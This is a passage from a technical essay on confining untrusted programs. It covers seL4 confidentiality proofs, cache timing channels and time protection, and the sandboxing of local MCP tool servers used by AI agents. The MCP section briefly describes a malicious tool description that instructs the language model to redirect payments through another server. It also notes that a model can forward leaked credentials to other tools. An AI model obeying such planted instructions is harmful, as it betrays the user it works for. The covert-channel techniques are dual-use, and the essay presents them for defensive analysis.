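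The proof was still valid, but only for a machine without the record. The researchers responded by looking for similar gaps in a more detailed model of the Arm instruction set, which other researchers had tested against real processors. They proved confidentiality for that model and connected it to the model of the kernel. This gives much better grounds for thinking the list of visible state is complete, though Lampson's worry about missing channels now applies to the hardware model.

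### Limiting authority or limiting information

The two definitions compare as follows on seL4:

| | Authority confinement | Noninterference (as nonleakage) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No program gains permissions beyond the policy | What a program observes doesn't depend on data that the policy keeps from it |
| Signalling by deleting a capability | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Restrictions | No passing of capabilities between labels | The same, plus fixed turns, polling and permanent links |
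| Effort | About 10 person-months, including integrity | About 51 more |
| Timing channels | Not covered | Not covered |

Noninterference is stricter than authority confinement here because its proof assumes authority confinement. In general, neither property implies the other. For example, if the tax program gained permission to write to a file that nobody else could ever read, its authority would grow, but no information would reach anyone.

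The 2013 theorem is an awkward fit for a program that a customer starts on demand, because it applies only once a startup program has created all the partitions, linked them and removed itself. Programs can still create and destroy others within a partition, so the customer could have her own partition, where her shell starts the tax program whenever she needs it. If the policy lets nothing flow from that partition to the author's partition, neither her shell nor the tax program can send the author anything through the channels in the model.

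But then her shell can't send him a bill either. If the policy allows the bill, the theorem no longer rules out the tax program sending him her accounts. To allow the bill but block the accounts, the designer has to reserve a separate partition for visiting programs, with its own memory and turns on the processor, before anyone knows what those programs will be. A trusted program must also clear the partition between programs. That trusted program, like the router manager in the access controller, would need so much authority that the theorems wouldn't cover it while it ran.

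The EROS constructor has none of these difficulties. It can check a program that arrived a minute ago, and the customer can delete the instance a minute later. For programs created on demand, authority confinement is the more practical definition if the customer can tolerate covert channels.

Limits on a program's permissions are enough for many customers. They prevent most of the harm if the main danger is that the program will damage files or, if badly written, be taken over by an attacker. Murray and van Oorschot mention systems whose components all come from trusted authors, where the concern is accidental leakage. An honest program is unlikely to accidentally encode a customer's income in the capabilities it deletes.

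A customer could also reasonably object to giving up interrupts for noninterference, because the system can still leak information. The 2013 proof doesn't cover timing, so a malicious tax program that can't signal through deletions may still signal through the processor's cache. The new scheduler also has its own timing channel, because a partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends. Murray and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware.

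Lampson's customer still has good reason to want more than authority confinement, because she needs to protect her data from a program that may be malicious. A kernel that guarantees only authority confinement could have many channels like the deletion channel. These are also easy to exploit, since they need no clock and other programs' activity doesn't garble the bits. Closing them forces the tax program to leak data through timing, which a system can at least make slower and less reliable.

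Designers can also use noninterference to search for channels. Kemmerer's matrix depends on an analyst listing every shared variable, and an analyst can forget one. Every channel in the model blocks a step of an unwinding proof until someone deals with it. The deletion channel turned up this way in a kernel that already had machine-checked proofs of correctness and integrity. Finding such channels seems to be the best reason to do the proof, even for people who then run the kernel with interrupts on.

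A sensible design uses noninterference for the few partition boundaries that stay fixed while a machine runs, and authority confinement for the programs that come and go inside them. The customer is then protected against covert channels only across those fixed boundaries, so two programs in the same partition could still signal to each other.

### Proofs and flaws in 2026

The original proof was for 32-bit Arm processors, and researchers later extended it to 64-bit RISC-V. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, for which it had already proved functional correctness and integrity. The new proof needed new techniques to handle the same sort of hardware state that Lyons had found. The 64-bit version has objects for virtual processors and floating-point units, and the kernel loads their contents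 into physical registers, where they may remain after a switch to another program (Barry, 2026).

Proofcraft has also relaxed the fixed schedule. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single schedule into the kernel and keep it while the system ran. Since version 15.0.0, a running system can load new schedules and switch between them. It might use long turns while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards, so that each partition responds faster. Proofcraft has verified the new mechanism. Changeable schedules make it easier to reserve time for a visiting tax program, though the links between partitions still have to be permanent.

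The guarantee applies only between the partitions in the schedule, which seL4 calls domains. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* notes that confidentiality does not hold between arbitrary threads, so a developer who puts everything in one domain gets no benefit from the theorem. According to its *Development Roadmap*, the foundation plans to finish proofs of a multicore design, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, in the third quarter of 2028.

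According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the first proof in 2009, or an integrity defect since integrity was proved. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of code and hardware behaviour that the proofs assume to be correct. The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the operations that manage the processor's caches. In July 2026, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* reported a fix for a possible crash on 32-bit Arm. A program could ask the kernel to carry out cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel didn't check whether it was mapped.

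Version 17.0.0, released later in the year, focused on areas outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes fixes in unverified configurations and an audit of the unproved code in verified ones. It thanks Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, for reporting a number of the issues. Because the release targeted unproved code, the fact that its announcement lists no flaws in proved code is only weak evidence for the proofs, much weaker than the record since 2009.

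The audit matters to the customer because a flaw in startup code or in an unverified configuration could expose her accounts as completely as a flaw in the proved code. The Foundation lists multicore support and support for Intel's virtualization extensions as unverified features that have caused defects in the past, and a developer may well turn them on for speed or convenience. The Foundation recommended that all users upgrade to 17.0.0, including those with verified configurations.

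## Closing timing channels

The 2013 seL4 proof does not cover timing, so a kernel can satisfy the proven property and still let the tax program leak the accounts to its author's program through the processor's cache. The two programs only have to take turns on the same processor; they don't need to share memory.

### Two programs and one cache

A cache is a small, fast memory in which the processor keeps copies of recently used data. Programs get the same results with or without it, but they run faster when the data they need is already there. When the cache is full, loading one item pushes another out.

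Suppose the tax program and its author's program take turns. The author's program fills the cache by reading its own data. The tax program then sends a 1 by reading a lot of its own memory, which pushes that data out, or a 0 by reading very little. On its next turn, the author's program reads its data again and times the read, and a slow read means a 1. Mullen's signal on Multics worked much the same way, but it needed a file that both programs could read.

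Processors hold other state of this kind, such as recent address translations and predictions about which way a program will branch. This state, called microarchitectural state, affects how fast programs run but not what they compute.

The kernel's code also passes through the cache. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues gave two programs separate parts of the cache and had one signal the other by choosing which system call to make. Each call loaded different kernel code, and the other program could detect the difference. The channel carried 395 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under a second.

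### Colouring, flushing and padding

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems provide time protection, just as they already provide memory protection. The kernel must either divide each piece of shared hardware state between partitions or reset it whenever it switches from one partition to another. The switch must also take a fixed amount of time. The kernel does this without relying on programs to cooperate, since a program written to leak data won't.

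Cache colouring divides the large caches. The address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, so each page of memory can only ever occupy one part, known as its colour. If the tax program gets only red pages and the author's program only blue ones, neither can push out the other's data. The number of colours is

S / (w × P),

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places where an item with a given address can go, and P is the size of a page. One of the test machines had an Arm processor with a 1 MiB cache and 16 places for each item. With 4 KiB pages, that makes 16 colours. The smallest data cache on the other machine, which had an Intel processor, held 32 KiB with 8 places, so it had only one colour and the kernel couldn't divide it.

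Colouring works even when programs run at the same time on different cores. But it leaves each program with less cache, and partitions can't share any pages, even for reading. A KeyKOS factory, which lets all its instances read the same program pages, would have to make a separate copy of those pages for each partition. Each partition also needs its own copy of the kernel, so Ge and colleagues added an operation to seL4 that clones the kernel's code and nearly all its data into a partition's own memory. A program needs a capability to use this operation.

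Flushing resets the state that the kernel can't divide, including the small caches inside each core. In the worst case, flushing these caches took 27 microseconds on the Intel processor and 45 on the Arm one. Flushing every cache took about 0.5 and 1.2 milliseconds, which is a long time if the kernel switches partitions every 10 milliseconds. Flushing works only if the programs take turns, so it can't protect a cache that another core is using at the same time, or a core that runs two programs at once (hyperthreading). In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray call hyperthreading "fundamentally insecure" and would never let two partitions share a core this way.

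Padding is necessary because the flush can leak information. The processor has to write changed data back to memory before it clears the cache, so the flush takes longer if the tax program has changed more data. The author's program can detect this from how long it waits for its turn. The kernel therefore starts the next partition only after a fixed time that allows for the slowest possible flush. The padding can also absorb the delay that a partition causes by making a system call just before its turn ends, a channel that the 2013 scheduler left open. Like Lampson's enforcement rule, padding hides variation in resource use by always using the maximum, and it fails if that maximum is set too low.

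Finally, the kernel blocks a partition's interrupts while another partition is running, so the tax program can't set a timer to interrupt its author's turn. Device drivers can still use interrupts, which the 2013 proof did not allow.

### Leakage before and after

Ge and colleagues measured how much the receiver learned, on average, from each symbol that the sender transmitted. Because noise makes such an estimate come out above zero even when there is no channel, they also shuffled the measurements at random, which removes any real connection, and calculated how high the estimate could go by chance. They counted anything above that limit as evidence of a leak. The table shows some of their results in thousandths of a bit, with the limit in brackets:

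| Shared state | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Innermost instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

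On the Arm processor, no measurable channel remained. On the Intel processor, the second-level cache still leaked about 0.05 bit per symbol. The likely cause was the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need, because turning it off cut the leak to 0.006 bit. If the programs exchanged a symbol every 20 milliseconds, 0.05 bit per symbol would leak a 256-bit key in under two minutes.

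Cloning the kernel reduced the system-call channel from 0.79 bit per symbol to 0.0006. Ge and colleagues treat anything below 0.001 as closed or negligible, but this estimate was above its noise limit of 0.0001. If it is right, a sender with a good error-correcting code could leak the key in about a quarter of an hour at the test's rate of one symbol every 2 milliseconds.

The protection had little effect on speed. With half the cache, most of the benchmark programs ran less than 1 percent slower on Arm and less than 2 percent slower on Intel. In a test of the full mechanism, with 10-millisecond turns and a hostile program constantly using the caches, the benchmark programs ran between 5.5 percent slower and 5.8 percent faster. Some sped up because the hostile program could no longer push out their data. Both programs in this test were always busy, so the figures don't include the processor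 time that fixed turns waste when a partition has nothing to do.

### What ordinary processors lack

A processor's instruction set is in effect a contract between hardware makers and programmers. It specifies what each instruction computes, but not how long the instruction takes or how to reset the state that affects its speed.

The Intel processor had no instruction for flushing only the innermost caches, so the kernel had to push out their contents by reading through a large buffer and following a long chain of jumps. Whether this clears everything depends on the caches' replacement policy, which Intel doesn't document. Sison wrote in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (July 2026) that the Intel and Arm processors in this research had no way to flush many kinds of state inside the core. Some of the features responsible couldn't be turned off.

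The researchers therefore ask manufacturers for a stricter contract. The operating system must be able to divide or reset every piece of state that affects timing, each reset must have a known maximum duration, and the hardware should provide a way to wait until a set time. According to *Time Protection*, the Sydney researchers' project page at Trustworthy Systems, complete time protection isn't possible on current hardware.

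### The temporal fence

RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may extend, so researchers could try out the missing instruction. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed a temporal fence, `fence.t`, which makes the timing of execution after the fence independent of execution before it. It resets only the state inside the core, because the kernel can divide the state outside the core by colouring.

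*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes three versions of the fence built into CVA6, a RISC-V core that executes instructions in program order. The fence also pads its own duration. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), the fence closed every known channel of this kind on that processor. It added 0.4 percent to the core's circuitry and took no longer than flushing the data cache.

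Faster processors are harder to reset because they reorder instructions as they run. They also keep reassigning a program's registers within a larger set of physical registers, and track the assignments in a table. That table affects timing, so the fence should clear it, but clearing it would lose the program's data. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, solved this by having the kernel save the registers to memory first and restore them afterwards. They tried it on OpenC910, a commercial design that already had most of the necessary instructions, and had to add only one.

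With a switch every 10 million clock cycles, programs ran 1.0 percent slower on average and at most 1.6 percent slower. The published measurements cover the data cache, the instruction cache and one branch predictor, and show no remaining leak in any of them. The broader claim that the method closes every channel inside the core depends on the reset reaching all of the core's hidden state.

A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add `fence.t` to the standard, and the company PlanV plans to verify the instruction's hardware implementation. Until manufacturers adopt `fence.t` or something similar, the customer is unlikely to have this protection on her own computer.

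### Proving a claim about time without measuring it

Heiser and colleagues argued that a proof about timing doesn't require knowing exactly how long each instruction takes in every situation, which manufacturers don't publish. Let m be all the hardware state that affects the speed of the running program, and let f(m) be the time its next step takes. The function f can remain unknown as long as it always gives the same time for the same state.

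If two machines differ only in the customer's income, and the author's program begins its turn with the same m and clock reading on both, its first step takes the same time on both. So does each later step, provided that nothing in m comes to depend on the income. Colouring and flushing keep m the same on both machines, and padding does this for the clock reading. This turns the timing problem into a problem about stored state, which the seL4 researchers already knew how to handle.

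Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, turned this into a machine-checked definition, a form of nonleakage. Earlier definitions couldn't distinguish a message the policy allows from a forbidden signal passing through the cache at the same time.

The definition was also hard to apply to seL4 because the contents of a cache depend on the exact order in which a program uses memory, and both the compiler and the processor may change that order. Buckley and colleagues therefore track only the set of addresses that the kernel might touch during a partition's turn, and prove their result for every possible order. The set can include addresses that the kernel never touches, as long as they are all within the partition's own memory.

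Their theorem is conditional. In simplified form, it says:

secure apart from timing ∧ touched addresses stay within the partition ∧ correct switches ⇒ secure including timing through hardware state.

"Secure" here means that the system satisfies the 2013 confidentiality property, extended to cover the touched addresses. Isabelle/HOL has checked the implication, but the researchers still have to prove that seL4 meets the conditions on the left.

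### Why flushing can be verified and prefetching cannot

Even cloned kernels shared a little data, and whether that data was in the cache could reveal what the previous partition had done. Ge and colleagues had the kernel prefetch the shared data, reading all of it at every switch so that it would always be in the cache.

When Buckley and colleagues tried to verify this step, they found that it doesn't put the cache into a fixed state. The processor has to discard something only when the kernel reads an item that isn't already in the cache, and which item it discards may depend on what earlier programs did. A proof would therefore need the processor's exact rules for discarding data, which manufacturers generally don't publish. A flush instruction has a much simpler specification. It sets the state to a fixed value whatever was there before, and the proof requires no other facts about how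 the cache works.

For now, seL4 can avoid the problem. Buckley and colleagues found that the kernel could divide nearly all the shared data between partitions and always used the rest in the same order. They also moved the flush earlier in the switch and dropped an unnecessary copying step. Measurements on the CVA6 core still showed no leak through the kernel's code.

### The proof in 2026

Work stopped when the research grant ran out and resumed in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur. By then the main obstacle was the size of the existing seL4 proofs. Many of them depend on memory reads changing nothing, but under the original plan every read added an address to the set. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (June 2026), Sison counted more than 685 places where this had broken existing proofs, not including those the researchers had already repaired.

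The new plan fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it, so reads no longer change the model's state. In July, Sison said that integrating time protection into the seL4 proofs was still ongoing, but hardware support was available by then. Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on the CVA6 core, had a fence with padding and a large cache that the kernel could divide into partitions of different sizes and flush one partition at a time.

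*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that the proof was unfinished in September. The researchers were still proving the rule about references for the kernel's abstract specification, and then had to carry the result down to the C code. That step isn't automatic, because the C code uses addresses that don't appear in the specification. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) had begun work on this gap. Even when complete, this part of the proof will cover only partitions that never communicate.

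### One-way communication

The customer may want the tax program to receive new tax rates from its author without being able to send anything back. Shared memory that the tax program can only read doesn't ensure this, although the 2013 proof treats it as a one-way link. The tax program's reads change which parts of the shared page are in the cache, so it can signal to its author much as it could through the program pages that a KeyKOS factory shares.

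Notifications have a similar problem. When the author's program sends one, the kernel has to write to the tax program's memory, and the time this takes depends on that program's state. Buckley and colleagues warn that padding the call wouldn't be enough, because the operation also leaves traces in the core's caches.

In the 2025 thesis *A usable system model for time protection*, Sethu evaluated ways to make such links truly one-way on seL4. For shared memory, the method that worked was to give each side its own page and have the kernel copy the data across during the switch. Sison puts the overhead at about 19 to 34 percent per page. Reserving some cache colours for shared pages wastes space and still requires a flush between turns. In Sethu's measurements, prefetching instead of flushing leaked information when the shared area was too large.

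By September 2026, the researchers were using Cheshire's new cache, which can flush only the part that holds the shared page. They were still adding the padding for this flush and had not yet verified either kind of link. The existing seL4 proofs treat permission to communicate as all or nothing, but a one-way link needs a policy that permits the flow through memory and forbids the one through the cache. The 2023 definition can express such a policy.

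### Channels that would remain

The proof assumes a single core. If the tax program and its author's program ran on two cores at once, the tax program could signal by using the connection to main memory heavily or lightly, while the author's program measured how much capacity was left. Heiser and colleagues call this channel trivial to implement and say that no mainstream processor can prevent it. Intel's limits on each core's share of the connection are only approximate. The customer could avoid the problem by letting only one partition run at a time, but cores would sit idle whenever that partition didn't need them all.

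Buckley and colleagues also leave out state outside the processor chip, such as state in memory controllers, and physical effects such as power use, temperature, sound and electromagnetic emissions. They note that someone generally has to be near the machine to use a physical channel.

Time protection also can't determine when the customer's own programs should send something out. If her shell bills the tax program's author as soon as the program finishes, he can tell from the bill's arrival time how long the program ran, which the program can control to send him information. The kernel can hold the bill until a set time, but Heiser and colleagues leave the system's designer to choose a time late enough for the slowest legitimate run. If the tax program can run past that time, it can still send its author a bit by making the bill late.

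## Confining AI agents' tool servers on the user's machine

Most people who now give private data to untrusted programs have neither a verified kernel nor a processor with a temporal fence, and many use an AI agent on an ordinary laptop. If the customer asks an agent to work out her tax, the agent may pass her accounts to a program that a stranger wrote and she installed in a few clicks.

### How an agent calls a tool

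A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program. An agent combines the model with a client, an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. A tool server is a program that offers functions for the agent to call. With a tax server, a question goes through these steps:

1. The client starts the server and asks which tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes.
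2. The client sends the model the customer's question together with this list.
3. The model replies with a request to call the tax tool. It fills in the arguments, such as the figures from her accounts or the name of the file that holds them.
4. The client passes the request to the server, perhaps after asking the customer to approve it.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result, usually text.
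6. The client adds the result to the text that the model works from, and the model either requests another call or writes its answer.

In Lampson's terms, the server is the service, and the client calls it on the customer's behalf.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common format for these exchanges. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way to connect agents to outside resources. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP programs. For servers on the user's machine, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text over the server's standard input and output. These are the same streams that the shell connects to files for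 `cat`.

### What the protocol leaves to others

Model Context Protocol (2026), the current specification, dates from July 2026. One of its design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The client therefore sends each server only the information that server needs. But this limits only what a server receives through the protocol, and a local server can also use the operating system.

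The client runs under the customer's user account, and by default the operating system runs any subprocess under the same account. The tax server can therefore open her letters and delete her photographs, just as the solitaire game could. It also inherits the client's environment variables, which often contain passwords for online services, unless the client removes them. Approving each tool call doesn't limit this access, because the approval applies to the request and not to the rights of the process that receives it.

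Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." It leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that installs local servers with one click to show the user the exact command it will run and get her approval. The client *should* also run the server in a sandbox with few privileges, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, so a client can follow every mandatory rule and still give the server all of the user's rights.

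Earlier versions of the protocol let the client tell a server which directories to work in, known as roots. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol left each server or its host to enforce these limits. The July version deprecates roots, although Model Context Protocol (2026) says they will keep working for at least twelve months. The replacement is to pass paths as arguments or put them in the server's configuration, which restricts a malicious server no better than roots did.

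### Lampson's leaks in a local server

MCP is a stateless protocol, but its servers can still keep data from earlier requests, so it doesn't enforce Lampson's rule of memorylessness. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each request to contain everything needed to process it and forbids servers from relying on earlier requests for context. The specification also advises clients not to end the server process with each task or conversation, so one process may handle many unrelated jobs. If an accountant uses the agent for two customers, the tax server could hide the first customer's figures in the second customer's return, as in Lampson's leak 0.

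Starting a new process for each client would prevent this, provided the old one left no files behind. Statelessness makes replacing the process fairly easy, because a new one can answer most requests as well as the old one. The exceptions are requests in which the client sends back a reference to data the server stored earlier.

Leaks 1 to 3 are easy to carry out. Because the server has the customer's rights, it can write her accounts into a folder that her computer syncs with a shared online drive, or send them to the server's author over the network.

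Logs are a less obvious way for data to leak. A server may write anything to its error stream, and the client may capture, forward or ignore the text. The protocol used to have its own log messages, but the July version deprecates them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, recommends the error stream or OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending monitoring data to a collector. If the tax server's author receives crash reports this way, the reports are a legitimate channel, like the bill, and the server can encode the user's accounts in them.

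The server may also be able to get the client to send data on its behalf. It can supply icons as web addresses, which the client fetches, and it can put data in those addresses. The specification requires clients to treat icons as untrusted but allows icons to come from the web. It does forbid clients from automatically fetching parts of a tool's argument description from the network, which closes a similar path. The customer therefore has to trust the client, much like Lampson's supervisor, not to help the server leak data.

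Finally, the server can vary its load on the processor and caches, and another program on the laptop can time the effect.

### Containers, system sandboxes and WebAssembly

A container gives a program its own view of the file system and network while sharing the kernel with everything else on the machine. The client could start the tax server in a container that holds the server's code, an empty scratch folder and a read-only view of the accounts folder. A firewall can block the server's network access or permit only certain addresses.

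A read-only folder in a container restricts a server slightly less than a transitively read-only capability would. On Linux, the folder may contain a socket, a special file that connects to a running program. The server can send data to that program through the socket even though it can't change the folder. In KeyKOS, by contrast, a program that tried to fetch a key to another program through a sense key would get a null key.

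Operating systems also have built-in sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux. These leave the file system in place and add a second set of rules for one process and any programs it starts. When the tax server tries to read the customer's letters, the kernel blocks it, even though her account's permissions would allow it. Huang and colleagues list two tools from 2025 that confine programs this way: nono, which uses both Seatbelt and Landlock, and Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

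WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside a host program. A WebAssembly program can calculate and use its own block of memory, but it has no instruction for making a system call, and the only outside functions it can call are those the host supplies. A component that gets no such functions has no authority, like Dennis and Van Horn's inferior sphere with an empty C-list. WASI, a standard set of host functions, provides access to files through handles for particular directories. These handles work much like capabilities.

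Of the three, this is the closest to a capability system, but it suits existing tool servers least. Bühler and colleagues cite a figure of 93.3 percent for servers written in JavaScript or Python. Many of these rely on libraries that expect an ordinary operating system. Tool servers can still be run under WASI, as Huang and colleagues describe with MCP-SandboxScan, which detects outside data leaking into a server's output.

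With suitable settings, the three methods compare like this:

| Leak | Container | System sandbox | WebAssembly component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained memory | Closed by a new container for each job | Closed by a new process and an empty scratch folder | Closed by a new instance |
| Files | Only folders the client mounts | Only paths the rules permit | Only directories the host supplies |
| Network | Blocked or limited by a firewall | Blocked or limited by rules | None unless the host supplies it |
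| Logs | Open if the client forwards them | Open if the client forwards them | Open if the host supplies an error stream and forwards it |
| Timing | Open | Open | Open |

A WebAssembly host can also withhold the clock, which makes it harder for the component to receive a timing signal, but the tax server can still send one without a clock.

### AgentBound's permission manifests

Someone still has to choose the settings. AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container and uses a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs. Bühler and colleagues adapted the manifest's vocabulary from Android's app permissions. It covers files, environment variables, other programs, the network, devices such as the camera, and a few other resources such as the clipboard. They call the entries capabilities, but each entry only names a kind of permission and gives no access by itself.

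The tax server's manifest might contain "read files" and "outgoing network access". When the server starts, the customer turns these into specific permissions, such as read-only access to one folder and connections to one web address. If the agent requests a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the launch.

Developers are eventually supposed to supply the manifests, but to get started, Bühler and colleagues had language models write them for 296 of the most popular servers. One model read each server's code and documentation and wrote five drafts, which another model merged into a final version. According to these manifests, 83.1 percent of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6 percent read environment variables and 74.1 percent read files.

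The researchers then asked the developers of 96 servers whether the manifests were right. Only 21 gave a verdict, and 17 of those verdicts were favourable, which gives the headline accuracy of 80.9 percent. Another four developers were still discussing the question, and 71 never replied. One who objected pointed out that his server used only online services and did not need to read files.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and comparing the models' manifests with these gives better evidence. The two versions were identical for 28 servers. Across all 48, the models agreed with the researchers on 787 of 816 decisions about whether to include a permission, although many of these decisions were easy because a typical server needs only a few of the 17 possible permissions. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the models left out a permission that the researchers had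 included. The models therefore mostly erred on the safe side, since a missing permission can make an honest server fail, but an unnecessary one can let a dishonest server leak information.

### What the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues first tested a server of their own that reads the user's SSH private key, which can give access to other computers, and sends it over the network. Without the container, it succeeded. When the container blocked only the network, the server could read the key but not send it. When the container also blocked access to the file, the server could do neither. Blocking only the network is confinement in Lampson's sense, since the server has the secret but can't pass it on. Blocking access to the file protects it, but doesn't help when the user wants the server to read it.

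They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped eight, including two that secretly replaced the address they were supposed to contact. It failed to stop five, and the result for the last, which combined several attacks, depended on the attack. The five either stayed within their permissions or targeted the language model rather than the computer. One of them had a tool description containing an instruction to redirect payments that the model made through another server.

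The protection added little delay. Five servers took 89 to 433 milliseconds longer to start, and common operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. Every server started in under a second, excluding download and installation time, so an accountant could reasonably use a new container for each client.

The order in which AgentBound sets up a container is more worrying, because the container installs the server's package from a public registry before restricting the network. Packages can run their own code during installation. If the container already has access to the accounts, that code could apparently send them out before the firewall is in place. A client could follow the order used in KeyKOS, installing the package in an empty container and adding the accounts later.

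### File access in 21,097 servers

An honest server can also have more access than its job requires. Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified the 4,806 they could run. Of these, 787 (16.4 percent) could work with files although their stated function didn't suggest it. They treat this figure as a coarse screening signal. A server that remembers notes, for instance, has a good reason to save a file, so the 787 servers are candidates for inspection, not necessarily unsafe.

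To find actual flaws, they planted fake credentials outside the folders that a tool should need and ran three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, a manipulated request had to make the server disclose the credentials.
2. In a sandbox, an ordinary request had to work.
3. In the same sandbox, the manipulated request had to fail.

They confirmed 150 cases, a few of them from other evidence, such as a file that the server had written. The sandbox, which used Seatbelt, contained all 150, but only because a case had to pass the third test to count, which excluded any case in which the sandbox failed. The result therefore shows that narrow file rules can stop real flaws without breaking the ordinary request in the test, but not how often they would.

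The study also describes two flaws in Anthropic's own server for Git, a system that tracks changes to files. In one, a tool for adding files to a project accepted files from elsewhere on the computer, and another tool would then display their contents. Servers with such flaws are confused deputies. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

These are failures of protection more than of confinement. The credentials generally went back to the client, and Lampson allows a confined program to return anything to its caller. The credentials may go further if the model then passes them to another tool. Huang and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the server's code, so their results provide little evidence about a tax server that deliberately tries to send the customer's accounts to its author.

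### A factory-style check of a tax tool

For that danger, the customer can borrow the method of the KeyKOS factory. She lists everything the tax server would have when it starts, and marks as a hole anything that could carry data to someone other than the client. Suppose the author's server asks for the following:

| Grant | Hole? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read its own code and libraries | No | Allow |
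| Read the folder with the accounts | No, if the folder contains no sockets | Allow |
| Write to a scratch folder | No, if the folder is new and no other program can read it | Allow, and delete the folder afterwards |
| Start other programs | No, if they run in the same sandbox | Allow |
| Download tax rates from the author's website | Yes | Refuse, and have the client download them first |
| Send crash reports to the author | Yes | Refuse, and discard the error stream |
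| Display an icon from a web address | Yes, through the client | Accept only an image that the server supplies directly |

After these changes, no holes remain and she can hand over her accounts. The client's download reveals nothing about the accounts as long as it happens before she hands them over and requests the same file for every customer. Like the factory's check, this one covers only overt channels.

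The author might insist on the connection to his website, for example because the server checks its licence there. The customer then has to decide whether she would be willing to send him the accounts herself, because the server can send all of them over that connection. If she wouldn't, she should look for another tax server.

### Where a manifest differs from a factory

A factory builds the instance from the same components it checked, so its answer always matches what the instance receives. A manifest is a text file that the author supplies. The author gains nothing by leaving out a permission, since the container then withholds it, but the customer depends on separate software (the client, Docker and the Linux kernel) to enforce the manifest correctly. That software has millions of lines of code, compared with about 50,000 for all of KeyKOS's trusted software.

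The manifest also covers less. AgentBound can set detailed limits for files, environment variables and the network, but it can only allow or deny access to a camera or microphone entirely. Detailed control of the clipboard, location and notifications would need an additional trusted program, which Bühler and colleagues only propose. The vocabulary has no entry for the error stream or for icons that the client fetches. The manifest also doesn't identify holes, so a customer who sees "read files" and "outgoing network access" side by side must work out for herself that the second makes the first dangerous.

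A factory's list of holes includes those of the other factories it uses, but a manifest describes only its own container. If the tax server sends figures to an online currency converter, the manifest shows that the server needs the network and the customer's settings show the converter's address, but neither shows where the converter might send the figures next.

Allowing even one network address may let the server leak the accounts, because the firewall checks where data goes but not what it contains. If the address belongs to the author, the server can send him all of them. If it belongs to a reputable company, he may still be able to collect them through his own login there, since many online services let users store or publish data. AgentBound also converts each permitted name into numerical addresses when the container starts. Unrelated websites often share such addresses, so the rule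 may allow more sites than the one the customer approved. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't prevent attacks that stay within the declared policy.

Judging by their manifests, about five in six of the most popular servers use network connections, so a customer who accepted none would have to reject them. She could keep some of them by having a trusted program make the connections and send only requests from a fixed list, such as a request for this year's tax rates. A server could then leak data only through which requests it chose and when it made them. This would work for a tax calculator, but not for a server whose job is to pass her data to an online service.

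## Remote tool servers and the language model between tools

A sandbox on the customer's laptop can't confine a tool server that runs on someone else's computer. It also can't stop the agent's language model from taking what one tool returns and sending it out through another.

### When the service's owner has the machine

The operator of a remote tax server controls its hardware, operating system and network connection. He doesn't need any of the leaks Lampson described, because the customer's request sends her accounts directly to him, the person confinement is supposed to keep them from. Many agents also use language models that run on their makers' servers, so the customer may be sending her accounts to a remote service even if all her tools are local.

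She can send less data. A tax calculator needs her total income and deductions but probably not her clients' names, and a local program could compute the totals. This doesn't help with a bookkeeping site, which has to hold the full records.

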